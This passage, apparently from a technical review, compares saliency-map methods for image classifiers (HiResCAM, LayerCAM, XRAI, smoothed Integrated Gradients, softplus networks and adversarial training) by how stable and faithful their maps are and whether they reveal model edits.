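Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks only locations that the output layer used, provided the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. The map's cells then add up to the class score, apart from a constant. In such a network, the gradient equals the trained weights and doesn't depend on the image, so HiResCAM should be about as stable as Grad-CAM.

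Despite its name, HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping) has the same resolution as Grad-CAM at the same layer. At an earlier layer the cells are smaller, but the guarantee no longer applies.

LayerCAM (Jiang et al., 2021) uses those earlier layers. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes how the method uses the positive gradients at each location and then fuses maps from several layers. The shallow layers provide detail, while the deep layers provide evidence about the class. When networks learn to locate and outline objects from image labels alone, the fused maps work better than maps from a single layer.

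For a 224-pixel image, a shallow layer may have a grid of 56 by 56 cells, each 4 pixels wide, which is fine enough for a beak. However, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* reports that maps from shallow layers are often noisy and less specific to the class. It proposes RefineCAM, which uses a deep map to guide the shallow ones. *Region-CAM* (2025) describes the same problems with the shallow layers that LayerCAM uses.

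LayerCAM keeps only positive gradients, so it can miss the effect of an edit. If an edit makes a network count grass less strongly against a bird, the gradient for the grass feature rises but stays negative, and the map doesn't show the change. Fusion can also hide changes. If the deep map masks the shallow one, an edit that moves evidence from one 32-pixel cell to another will show up clearly, but a switch from beak to eye within a cell can only show up through the noisier shallow map.

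Finer-CAM explains the difference between the scores of the target class and a similar class, so features that both classes share largely cancel. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, this improved localisation on the bird images of CUB-200 for Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and a third method. Finer-CAM may therefore help with the kind of image on which Daroya and colleagues found most methods weakest, even though it does not make the grid cells smaller.

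### Removing noise from the middle layers

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) computes gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT maps at hidden layers. In ResNet-50, the middle layers have cells 8 or 16 pixels wide, close to the best size for the beak. In a network trained to outline tumours in tissue scans, an early layer's map marked individual cell nuclei, while the last layer's map marked only the tumour as a whole.

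Hidden-layer maps contain a checkerboard pattern caused by the layers that shrink the image. Such a layer moves its filter two pixels at a time, so different pixels are multiplied by different weights. Herdt and colleagues illustrate this with a 2 by 2 filter that has three weights of 1 and one of −1. At this step size, each 2 by 2 block of pixels gets the gradients 1, 1, 1 and −1, even if the image is uniform.

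Their simplest remedy changes only the backward pass, which computes the gradient. It makes four copies of the gradient array, shifts three of them by one pixel (one sideways, one down and one both ways) and averages all four. In the example, every pixel then has the value $(1+1+1-1)/4 = 0.5$.

This should also make the maps more stable. If a photograph moves one pixel to the right and we shift its map back, the −1 values land on different pixels, so half of the values change, but the averaged map stays the same.

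The pattern is partly real, though, because a network with this filter treats the four pixels differently. Averaging the gradients makes the map smoother and more stable without changing the network's predictions, but it also makes the map less faithful in its finest detail.

A second remedy replaces the shrinking layers with newly trained ones that imitate them. The resulting ResNet-50 classified 76.05% of ImageNet images correctly, against 76.15% for the original, but it is a different network. An engineer would have to train another set of replacement layers after an edit, and chance differences between the two sets could be mistaken for an effect of the edit. A third remedy, which makes the shifts in the forward pass, lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy from 73% to 53%.

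The simplest remedy reduced the total variation of gradient maps, a measure of how much neighbouring values differ, by an average of 19.5% across four networks. On ResNet-50 the reduction was 13.2%, so most of the variation remained.

Herdt and colleagues tested faithfulness with insertion and deletion. Insertion starts with a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, while deletion removes those pixels first from the original image. A good map makes the network's confidence rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion, so it has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. On ResNet-50, the best hidden-layer maps scored 0.706 for insertion and 0.044 for deletion, compared with 0.684 and 0.147 for Grad-CAM.

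The comparison favours the hidden-layer maps because their scores are the best from many layers and several variants. The best insertion score came from a layer with 16-pixel cells in the network with replacement layers, whereas the best deletion score came from a layer with 4-pixel cells in the original network. Averaged over layers and the three ImageNet networks, the simplest remedy improved DeepLIFT's insertion score by 0.8% but worsened its deletion score by 16%.

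Herdt and colleagues assume that a hidden cell mostly reflects the pixels beneath it. This assumption is safer in the middle of a network than at the end, where receptive fields are larger, but it still needs checking if the exact position of a change matters.

### Steadier pixel-level maps

Guided Integrated Gradients moves the pixels with the smallest derivatives first, so its path can change when the network does. Take a model with two pixels, both equal to 1, and a black baseline:

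$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 + 0.01\,x_1$$

At the baseline, the derivatives are 0.01 and 0, so $x_2$ moves first and rises to 1 while the output stays at zero. Then $x_1$ rises and receives the whole score, so the map is (1.01, 0). If an edit changes the last term to $0.01\,x_2$, the order reverses and the map becomes (0, 1.01). Ordinary Integrated Gradients gives (0.51, 0.50) before the edit and (0.50, 0.51) after it.

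A tiny edit to the network has moved the whole Guided Integrated Gradients score to the other pixel. The effect is probably smaller in photographs, which have thousands of pixels. An engineer could avoid it by recording the path chosen for the old network and using that path for the edited network too.

XRAI, from 2019, makes Integrated Gradients more stable. It divides the image into segments along visible edges, combines the pixel scores within each segment and ranks the segments. If a segment matches the 144 pixels of the beak, averaging reduces independent noise by a factor of 12, the best ratio in the table above, and keeps the beak's outline.

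The segments come from the photograph, so they are the same for two versions of a network, and any difference between the maps must come from the scores. However, changing the brightness could redraw the segments, and an edit that affects only part of a segment would seem to affect all of it. Crisp outlines may also make a map look more precise than the evidence behind it. *Region-CAM* also averages its maps over small groups of similar pixels, but it derives the groups from the network's own layers, so an edit could change the groups as well as the scores.

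Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average a method's maps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. They draw the copies uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image so that they can use the geometry of overlapping balls to guarantee robustness. The balls around two similar images overlap, and copies in the overlap contribute equally to both averages, so only the copies outside it can make the averages differ.

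For a smoothed map $h(x)$ and any altered image $\tilde x$ within a given distance, they state that

$$\cos\big(h(x), h(\tilde x)\big) \ \ge\ \frac{\lVert h(x)\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h(x)\rVert^2 + M^2V_U^2/V_S^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 if the maps point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. $M$ is the greatest possible length of an unsmoothed map, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in only one of the two balls.

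As printed, the guarantee can't hold for every network. The formula gives the cosine when the change is at right angles to the map, but a change in the direction opposite to the map can lower the cosine further. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = |x|$ is −1 below zero and 1 above it. With a radius of 1, the smoothed gradient is 0.25 at $x = 0.25$ and −0.25 at $x = -0.25$. These two maps point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1, which is below the formula's lower bound of 0.45.

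Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 images of handwritten digits at each setting, and no result violated the bound. The bound may therefore be a useful rule of thumb for such networks, but it isn't a certificate.

Even at face value, the bound is weak for photographs. On ImageNet, the guaranteed cosine was between 0.17 and 0.30. The smallest alteration covered is a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image whose values run from 0 to 1, that is about a third of one brightness step per colour value. Images also have so many values that the balls hardly overlap. For half of their volume to overlap at that distance, the radius would have to be about 144, but Wang and Kong used at most 3.5.

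Their measurements are more informative. They attacked Integrated Gradients maps of CIFAR-10 images. For an ordinarily trained network, smoothing raised the overlap between the maps' top pixels before and after the attack from 0.47 to 0.53, and a rank correlation from 0.17 to 0.38. For two of the three networks trained to resist attacks, however, smoothing lowered both scores. In the grid test described earlier, smoothing barely changed localisation on ImageNet (0.402 without it and 0.409 with it), so at these settings it improved stability without much loss of localisation.

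### A benchmark with BlurIG, Grad-CAM and a hybrid

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, from a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR) compares eleven methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. It uses ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. One of the methods is a hybrid that averages Integrated Gradients maps over noisy copies of the image.

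The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives these ImageNet results. The study measured stability with max-sensitivity under small image noise, so lower values are better. IG-IDGI is a variant of Integrated Gradients that discards part of the gradient at each step as noise.

| Method | Max-sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Max-sensitivity, ViT-Base | Max-sensitivity, CLIP | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 (lower is better) |
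|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-IDGI | 0.120 | 0.641 | 0.153 | 0.377 | 0.063 |
| Hybrid | 0.196 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 0.501 | 0.058 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.350 | 0.256 | 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.055 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.363 | 0.289 | 0.364 | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| BlurIG | 0.369 | 0.272 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.049 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.299 | 0.630 | 0.165 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.814 | 0.564 | 0.083 |

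The hybrid comes closest here to being both fine and stable. It is more stable than ordinary Integrated Gradients on all three networks, and its insertion score on ResNet-50 is much better. Guided Integrated Gradients has the best deletion score but is no more stable than ordinary Integrated Gradients. BlurIG is more stable than Grad-CAM on every network, the opposite of what one would expect from the COSE study.

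Several features of the benchmark make its stability results hard to trust. The printed formula doesn't divide the change in a map by the map's magnitude, which would favour faint maps, as in the medical study by Repetto and colleagues. If the formula was used as printed, Grad-CAM's 0.575 on ResNet-50 would be a typical change of only 0.003 per pixel. If the researchers' program did divide by the magnitude, the same number would mean a large change.

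Some results are also implausible. With ViT-Base, the hybrid's max-sensitivity is exactly zero on seven of the ten medical data sets, although both the image and the averaged copies contain noise. Another method, which covers parts of the image in turn, scores exactly zero on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to its lack of randomness, but Grad-CAM uses no randomness either and its maps still change. The main paper also gives 50 steps and 25 noisy copies for the hybrid, while the supplement gives 25 steps and 5 copies.

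Kowsar and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and stability are separate properties, partly because stability differs a lot between methods while infidelity, a measure of how well a map predicts changes in the output, hardly differs. But they first rescale every map to run from 0 to 1, so its values no longer have the same units as the output. Infidelity may therefore not distinguish between the rescaled maps.

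Their broader finding, that the best method depends on the network and the images, is better supported. SmoothGrad had the best overall rank on ResNet-50 but one of the worst on ViT-Base. The overall rank averages ranks on six measures, so it can hide a weakness on one of them. SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 despite being the least stable method on ImageNet with all three networks.

### Setting the balance explicitly

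Tadesse and colleagues don't rely on a formula that happens to produce stable maps. They state what they want as a sum of penalties and search for the maps with the lowest total. For the map $E(x)$ of model $f$, the total is

$$\lambda_F L_F + \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_S L_S$$

The faithfulness penalty $L_F$ is the squared distance between $E(x)$ and the gradient $\nabla f(x)$. The robustness penalty $L_R$ is the sum of squared differences between the maps of similar images. The smoothness penalty $L_S$ is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels within a map. The user chooses the three weights $\lambda$.

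For example, suppose the gradient at one pixel is −1 in a photograph and 3 in a slightly brighter copy. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the scores in the two maps. With a faithfulness weight of 1, a robustness weight of $\lambda$ and no smoothness penalty, we minimise

$$(w_1+1)^2 + (w_2-3)^2 + \lambda(w_1-w_2)^2$$

Setting both derivatives to zero shows that the scores always average 1 and differ by $4/(1+2\lambda)$:

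| Robustness weight | Score in original | Score in brighter copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the same calculation, an edit that adds 1 to the gradient in both photographs raises both scores by 1 at any weight. If the edit adds 1 only in the original, the original's score rises by 0.625 and the copy's by 0.375 at a weight of 1.5. Stabilising the map therefore preserves an edit's effect when it is the same in all similar images, but weakens and spreads an effect that differs between them. The smoothness penalty does the same across neighbouring pixels, so it would spread an effect on the beak into the plumage.

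Tadesse and colleagues found that adding more noise in SmoothGrad doesn't always make its maps more stable. For the cubic function $x^3$, the smoothed gradient is $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$, so noise adds the same amount to every score. This makes the map less faithful but leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the robustness penalty, unchanged. For the exponential function, noise multiplies every score by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which makes both penalties worse. The method they proposed produced a full range of compromises between faithfulness and robustness for such functions.

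These tests used functions of three variables, and the robustness penalty treated all pairs of inputs as equally similar, even distant ones, which is a much broader demand than stability under a mild change to a photograph. A further test on ResNet-50 mainly checked that an approximate solution approached the exact one, and the resulting maps were compared with SmoothGrad's by eye. The definition of faithfulness also has the gradient's weaknesses, such as giving no credit to a variable once its effect has levelled off.

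### Tests on changed networks

Of the studies that measured these newer methods, only Herdt and colleagues tested the response to a change in the model. They applied the weight-randomisation test to a ResNet-34, using DeepLIFT maps at an early layer. Insertion and deletion scores generally got worse as they randomised more layers. Maps from a completely random network still had a slightly better deletion score than pure noise, so the network's architecture alone accounted for a little of the score. The maps therefore meet the minimum requirement, but the study didn't test them on a small edit to the model.

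Wang and Kong, Tadesse and colleagues, Kowsar and colleagues, and the 2026 paper on the entropy-regularised variant of Integrated Gradients all tested stability by changing the input. The hybrid is stable under image noise, but it may not reduce the noise that comes from training, since the same kind of averaging didn't help in the retraining study by Woerl and colleagues.

Tan's SenC metric could allow a more controlled test, because it can also compare responses to individual neurons. Switching off one neuron changes the model only slightly and has a measurable effect on the output, so researchers could check whether a method's maps change more when the output changes more. They would still need to cover parts of the image to find out whether the maps changed in the right place.

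## Does training the model differently ease the trade-off?

The methods described so far are meant to steady the maps of a network that is already trained. If a pixel-level map changes abruptly because the network's gradient does, a designer could instead train a network whose gradient changes gradually. Its plain gradient map would still score every pixel separately, so it could be steadier without being coarser.

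### Smoothing the activation function

Suppose a network sums $\max(0, x_i - 0.5)$ over a row of pixels, where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. A pixel's gradient is 0 if its brightness is below 0.5 and 1 if it is above. Brightening a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore changes its gradient from 0 to 1.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, replace ReLU with a version whose corner is rounded off. In theory they blur ReLU with a Gaussian, and in practice they use a close substitute called softplus:

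$$\mathrm{softplus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

Softplus is almost exactly ReLU when $\beta$ is very large and bends gently when $\beta$ is small. Its slope is $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$, which changes by at most $\beta/4$ per unit of $x$. With $\beta = 10$, the same brightening raises the pixel's score only from 0.475 to 0.525.

The example also shows why sharp transitions make a map look noisy. If brightness rises smoothly along the row, the ReLU network's map has an abrupt step where the brightness crosses 0.5, while the softplus network's map has a ramp. A real network has many such transitions, which produce speckle.

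### Expected frequency

Mehrpanah and colleagues measure this speckle with a Fourier transform, which splits a map into waves running across the image. Broad patches consist mostly of long waves (low frequencies), and speckle needs short ones (high frequencies). If $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's energy at frequency $\omega$, the expected frequency is

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

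A map with 80% of its energy at 2 waves per image width and 20% at 50 has an expected frequency of $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 50 = 11.6$. Before the transform, the researchers replace the pixel scores with values based on their ranks, so a few extreme scores can't dominate the result.

Expected frequency describes how a single map looks, not how stable it is. A fine checkerboard has a high expected frequency even if it never changes, and a broad blob has a low one even if it jumps from one side of the picture to the other.

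According to the informal version of the main theorem, when neighbouring pixels have similar values, as in photographs, the high-frequency part of the gradient map's spectrum is proportional to that of the network's function. A network with sharper transitions therefore has gradient maps with more fine speckle.

The proof relies on strong simplifications. It replaces the trained network with a kernel approximation, considers one training image, and assumes that brightness varies smoothly across the picture, which Mehrpanah and colleagues admit rules out edges. A second proof, which shows that rounding off ReLU makes the network smoother, appears to contain a slip. It adds $\beta$ where it should add the Gaussian's variance, $1/\beta$, so as printed it implies that a larger $\beta$ gives a smoother network.

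The experiments therefore matter more than the proofs. The researchers trained simple convolutional networks with different values of $\beta$ on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using ten random seeds for each data set. As predicted, expected frequency rose with $\beta$ on average on all three data sets. Batch normalisation generally increased high frequencies considerably, while depth made little difference. Adding random noise to the training images hardly changed the spectrum, so it is no substitute for a smoother activation function.

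### The explanation gap

SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network, and Grad-CAM uses only the network's last part. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat both as explanations of a smoother stand-in, $\tilde f$, for the real network $f$. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

$$\mathcal G(f, \tilde f) = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\rVert^2\, dx$$

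For the plain gradient the gap is zero, because the stand-in is the network itself. For most other methods nobody has direct access to the stand-in, so the researchers estimate the gap from the difference in expected frequency between the method's map and the plain gradient map:

$$\Delta\mathrm{EF} = \big|\mathrm{EF}(\text{gradient map}) - \mathrm{EF}(\text{method's map})\big|$$

The table gives the expected frequency, with the estimated gap in brackets, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000. The first two networks have the same design and were trained on Imagenette. The other two are standard networks trained on ImageNet.

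| Method | ReLU network | Softplus network ($\beta = 0.9$) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |

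Softplus cut the expected frequency of the plain gradient map by 48%, which left little for SmoothGrad to remove. The plain gradient map was then smoother than a SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network, and it had no explanation gap. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the largest gap on the Softplus network, but SmoothGrad's gap was slightly larger than Grad-CAM's on the ReLU network.

However, the estimated gap can be small even when maps differ seriously, because the energy at each frequency doesn't depend on where the highlights are. If a method shifted every highlight right by half the image's width, wrapping round at the edge, its map would have the same expected frequency and a $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$ of zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this invariance to shifts as an advantage, but it means that a small gap can't establish that a map marks the right place. Integrated Gradients has a gap near zero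 on all four networks, although its maps can differ a lot from the gradient's.

To keep the networks comparable, the researchers stopped training when validation accuracy reached 60% on Imagenette, where ordinary networks can exceed 95%. When they removed this cap and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks were less accurate, and the link between $\beta$ and high frequencies was less clear. It is therefore uncertain how much of the 48% reduction would remain in a network accurate enough to use.

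The activation function may also matter less in transformers. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two versions of ViT-B/16 on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with GELU, a smooth alternative. The ReLU version had a slightly lower expected frequency (0.239 compared with 0.248), the opposite of what their theory predicts.

### How curvature limits the change in a map

A smoother map is not necessarily a more stable one, but curvature connects the two. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the connection for a network with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ holds one weight per pixel and $H$ is a smooth activation function. The gradient map is

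$$\nabla f(x) = H'(w \cdot x)\, w$$

For a slightly altered image $x'$, only the factor $H'$ changes, so the map changes by

$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert = \big|H'(w \cdot x') - H'(w \cdot x)\big|\,\lVert w\rVert$$

The slope $H'$ can't change by more than its greatest rate of change, $\max|H''|$, times the change in $w \cdot x$. That change is in turn at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$. Together these give

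$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \max|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

With softplus, the map can change by at most the product of the activation function's maximum curvature, the squared length of the weights and the size of the change to the image. ReLU has no such limit. Softplus has a maximum curvature of $\beta/4$, so with $\beta = 10$, weights of length 2 and an image change of 0.01, the map can change by at most $2.5 \times 4 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. Halving $\beta$ halves this limit, and halving the weights quarters it.

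A similar limit for Integrated Gradients has an extra term for the slope of $H$, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel differences that change with the image.

The single layer leaves out the kind of instability that matters most here. Its gradient map is always the same pattern, $w$, and an altered image only makes that pattern brighter or dimmer. After rescaling, the map wouldn't change at all. Highlights can move only if several units with different patterns switch on and off. The same argument still works for a sum of such units, $f(x) = \sum_j a_j H(w_j \cdot x)$, where the limit becomes

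$$\max|H''|\,\sum_j |a_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The link between low curvature and stable maps extends to networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks it is a motivation for experiments, which is how Bhusal and colleagues use it.

### Adversarial training and smoothed feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues don't change the activation function. They use adversarial training, which searches for a small change $\delta$ to each training image that makes the network's error $L$ as large as possible, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered image:

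$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, and no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon$ was 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for Imagenette. As with training on brightened images, steady predictions don't guarantee a steady gradient.

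A third set of networks had a smoothing block after the first layer or block of layers. The smoothing block blurs each feature map with a 3 by 3 filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original feature maps. Because the original maps remain in the sum, the network can keep fine detail.

The researchers compared the three kinds of training on 1,000 images per data set that all three networks classified correctly. Sparsity here is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 if a single pixel has the whole score. Relative output stability divides the change in the map by the change in the network's class scores and takes the worst case over small image changes that preserve the prediction. Lower values are better. These are the results for gradient maps:

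| Data set | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
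| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the two data sets with small images, but on Imagenette it hardly changed them and lowered accuracy by 25 points.

The two measures of stability gave opposite results for adversarial training. Bhusal and colleagues also added random noise to the images, kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same, and compared the maps with SSIM. Adversarial training raised SSIM above that of the ordinary networks on all three data sets, and the smoothing block raised it further, especially with moderate to strong noise and most clearly on Imagenette. Relative output stability got worse with adversarial training and only partly recovered with smoothing.

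The researchers interpret this as a trade-off caused by adversarial training, but part of it may come from the measure they used. Suppose a small image change alters an ordinary network's map by 40% and its class scores by 0.2, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 20% and 0.08, the ratio rises to 2.5, although the map is twice as stable. Adversarial training is designed to reduce changes in the output, so it tends to shrink the ratio's denominator, the change in class scores. The formula also divides by the original map, which can inflate the ratio for sparse maps with many scores near zero.

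SSIM is the more relevant result for someone comparing maps of nearly identical photographs. But shared blank areas raise SSIM, and sparser maps have more of them. That could explain part of the improvement on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, though it can't explain much of the benefit of smoothing on Imagenette, where sparsity rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. The test covers only random noise, not the brightness changes, equalisation or flips that Daroya and colleagues used.

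The benefit of smoothing for relative output stability is less certain. Bhusal and colleagues also tried a mean filter, which weights all nine positions equally. By their printed formula, the Gaussian filter is so wide that its nine weights are within 5% of each other, which makes the two filters nearly the same. Yet their results differ by 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on Imagenette, more than the improvements of 0.01 and 0.11 credited to the Gaussian, so those improvements could be chance variation between training runs. On Fashion-MNIST, the improvement of 1.35 is well above the difference of 0.39 between the filters.

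To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels, filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels and measured how much performance fell. Higher scores are better. On Imagenette, gradient maps scored 0.13 with both ordinary and adversarial training, and 0.19 with smoothing. Integrated Gradients scored 0.33 with ordinary training, 0.40 with adversarial training and 0.38 with smoothing. Smoothing therefore didn't make the maps clearly less faithful, although each score also depends on how easily missing pixels disrupt the network.

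### What people thought of the maps

Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated gradient maps for ten images each from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They saw one map from each kind of training without knowing which was which, and scored two statements from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
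| Based on the map, I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When participants saw the maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed version easiest to understand, 27% preferred the map from adversarial training alone, and 15% preferred the one from ordinary training. Participants often called the ordinary maps too noisy and the adversarial ones sharper but incomplete.

The ratings show that people prefer cleaner maps, but the participants had no way of knowing which pixels each network used, so the ratings can't show that the maps are correct. The trust ratings are also a little worrying. On CIFAR-10, both adversarially trained networks make about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one, yet participants trusted their classifications more.

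### Explaining a different model

Retraining changes what the network relies on, so a stable map of the new network may be wrong about the old one. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture. They redrew test photographs in other visual styles, which replaced most of the texture but kept the outlines. On Tiny ImageNet, the ordinary network still recognised 7% of the images it had classified correctly before the change, compared with 15% to 21% for the adversarially trained networks.

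Lower accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and Zhu also stopped training an ordinary network early, so that its accuracy on normal photographs was similar to that of some adversarially trained networks. It too recognised only 7% of the redrawn images. Consistent with this, the adversarially trained networks' SmoothGrad maps were sparser and followed the objects' contours.

Suppose an ordinary classifier recognises a bird by the texture of its plumage, and an engineer retrains it adversarially to get a cleaner map. If the retrained network relies on the bird's outline, its map will correctly mark the outline, but the engineer won't learn from it that the original network relied on plumage. *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment* describes a method that trains a separate network to produce the maps, and aligns them with maps from an adversarially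 trained counterpart of the network being explained. The resulting maps could similarly show what the counterpart relies on instead of what the original network does.

The objection is decisive for someone who has to inspect an edit to an existing network. Retraining both versions before comparing them wouldn't solve the problem, because the extra training could weaken or erase the edit, and chance differences between the two runs would raise the noise floor.

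This objection is much weaker for someone who designs a network before deployment. If the smoother network is the one deployed, its plain gradient map describes the network people will use rather than a substitute for it. Mehrpanah and colleagues contrast this approach with filtering the maps afterwards, which leaves a mismatch of unknown size between the map and the network. The designer loses some accuracy instead, but that loss is easy to measure before choosing the smoother network.

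Adversarial training may also reduce accuracy less than the Imagenette results suggest. Zhang and Zhu's weakest adversarial setting lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on Tiny ImageNet. Since Bhusal and colleagues also used a very small perturbation limit on Imagenette, their 25-point loss may be due more to other training settings than to adversarial training itself. But a weaker setting might also stabilise the maps less.

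*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* proposes two methods and reports that both make maps more robust to deliberate attacks. The first adds a penalty during training that encourages the gradient to change slowly as the input changes. The second is a random smoothing technique for networks that are already trained. It needs no retraining but, like SmoothGrad, it explains a smoothed version of the network instead of the network itself.

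### Whether a smoother network shows its edits

Neither Mehrpanah and colleagues nor Bhusal and colleagues tested how sensitive the maps are to model edits. The first study compared networks by the expected frequency of their maps, which ignores where the highlights are. The second compared maps from networks trained in three ways but didn't check whether differences between the maps matched differences in what the networks relied on.

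There is some reason to expect that lower curvature would help. Take a single softplus unit with two pixels, both equal to 1, and weights of 1 and −1. An edit changes only the second weight, from −1 to −0.9. The gradient map changes as follows:

| Smoothness | Map before | Map after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 10$ | (0.50, −0.50) | (0.73, −0.66) | (0.23, −0.16) |
| $\beta = 0.4$ | (0.50, −0.50) | (0.51, −0.46) | (0.01, 0.04) |

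With the sharper unit, the score changes most at the first pixel, whose weight the edit didn't touch. The second pixel's score moves in the wrong direction for an increased weight. The edit causes this by making the whole unit more active, which strengthens its entire pattern. With the smoother unit, the change is smaller, but it is mostly at the right pixel and in the right direction. Whether this carries over to deep networks is unknown.

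Editing the network could also undo the smoothness. Fine-tuning leaves softplus in place but can increase the weights, and the limit on how much the map can change grows with the square of the weights. Adversarial training changes only the weights, so ordinary fine-tuning might gradually remove its effect. As with pruning, an engineer would then have to measure the noise floor before and after the edit.
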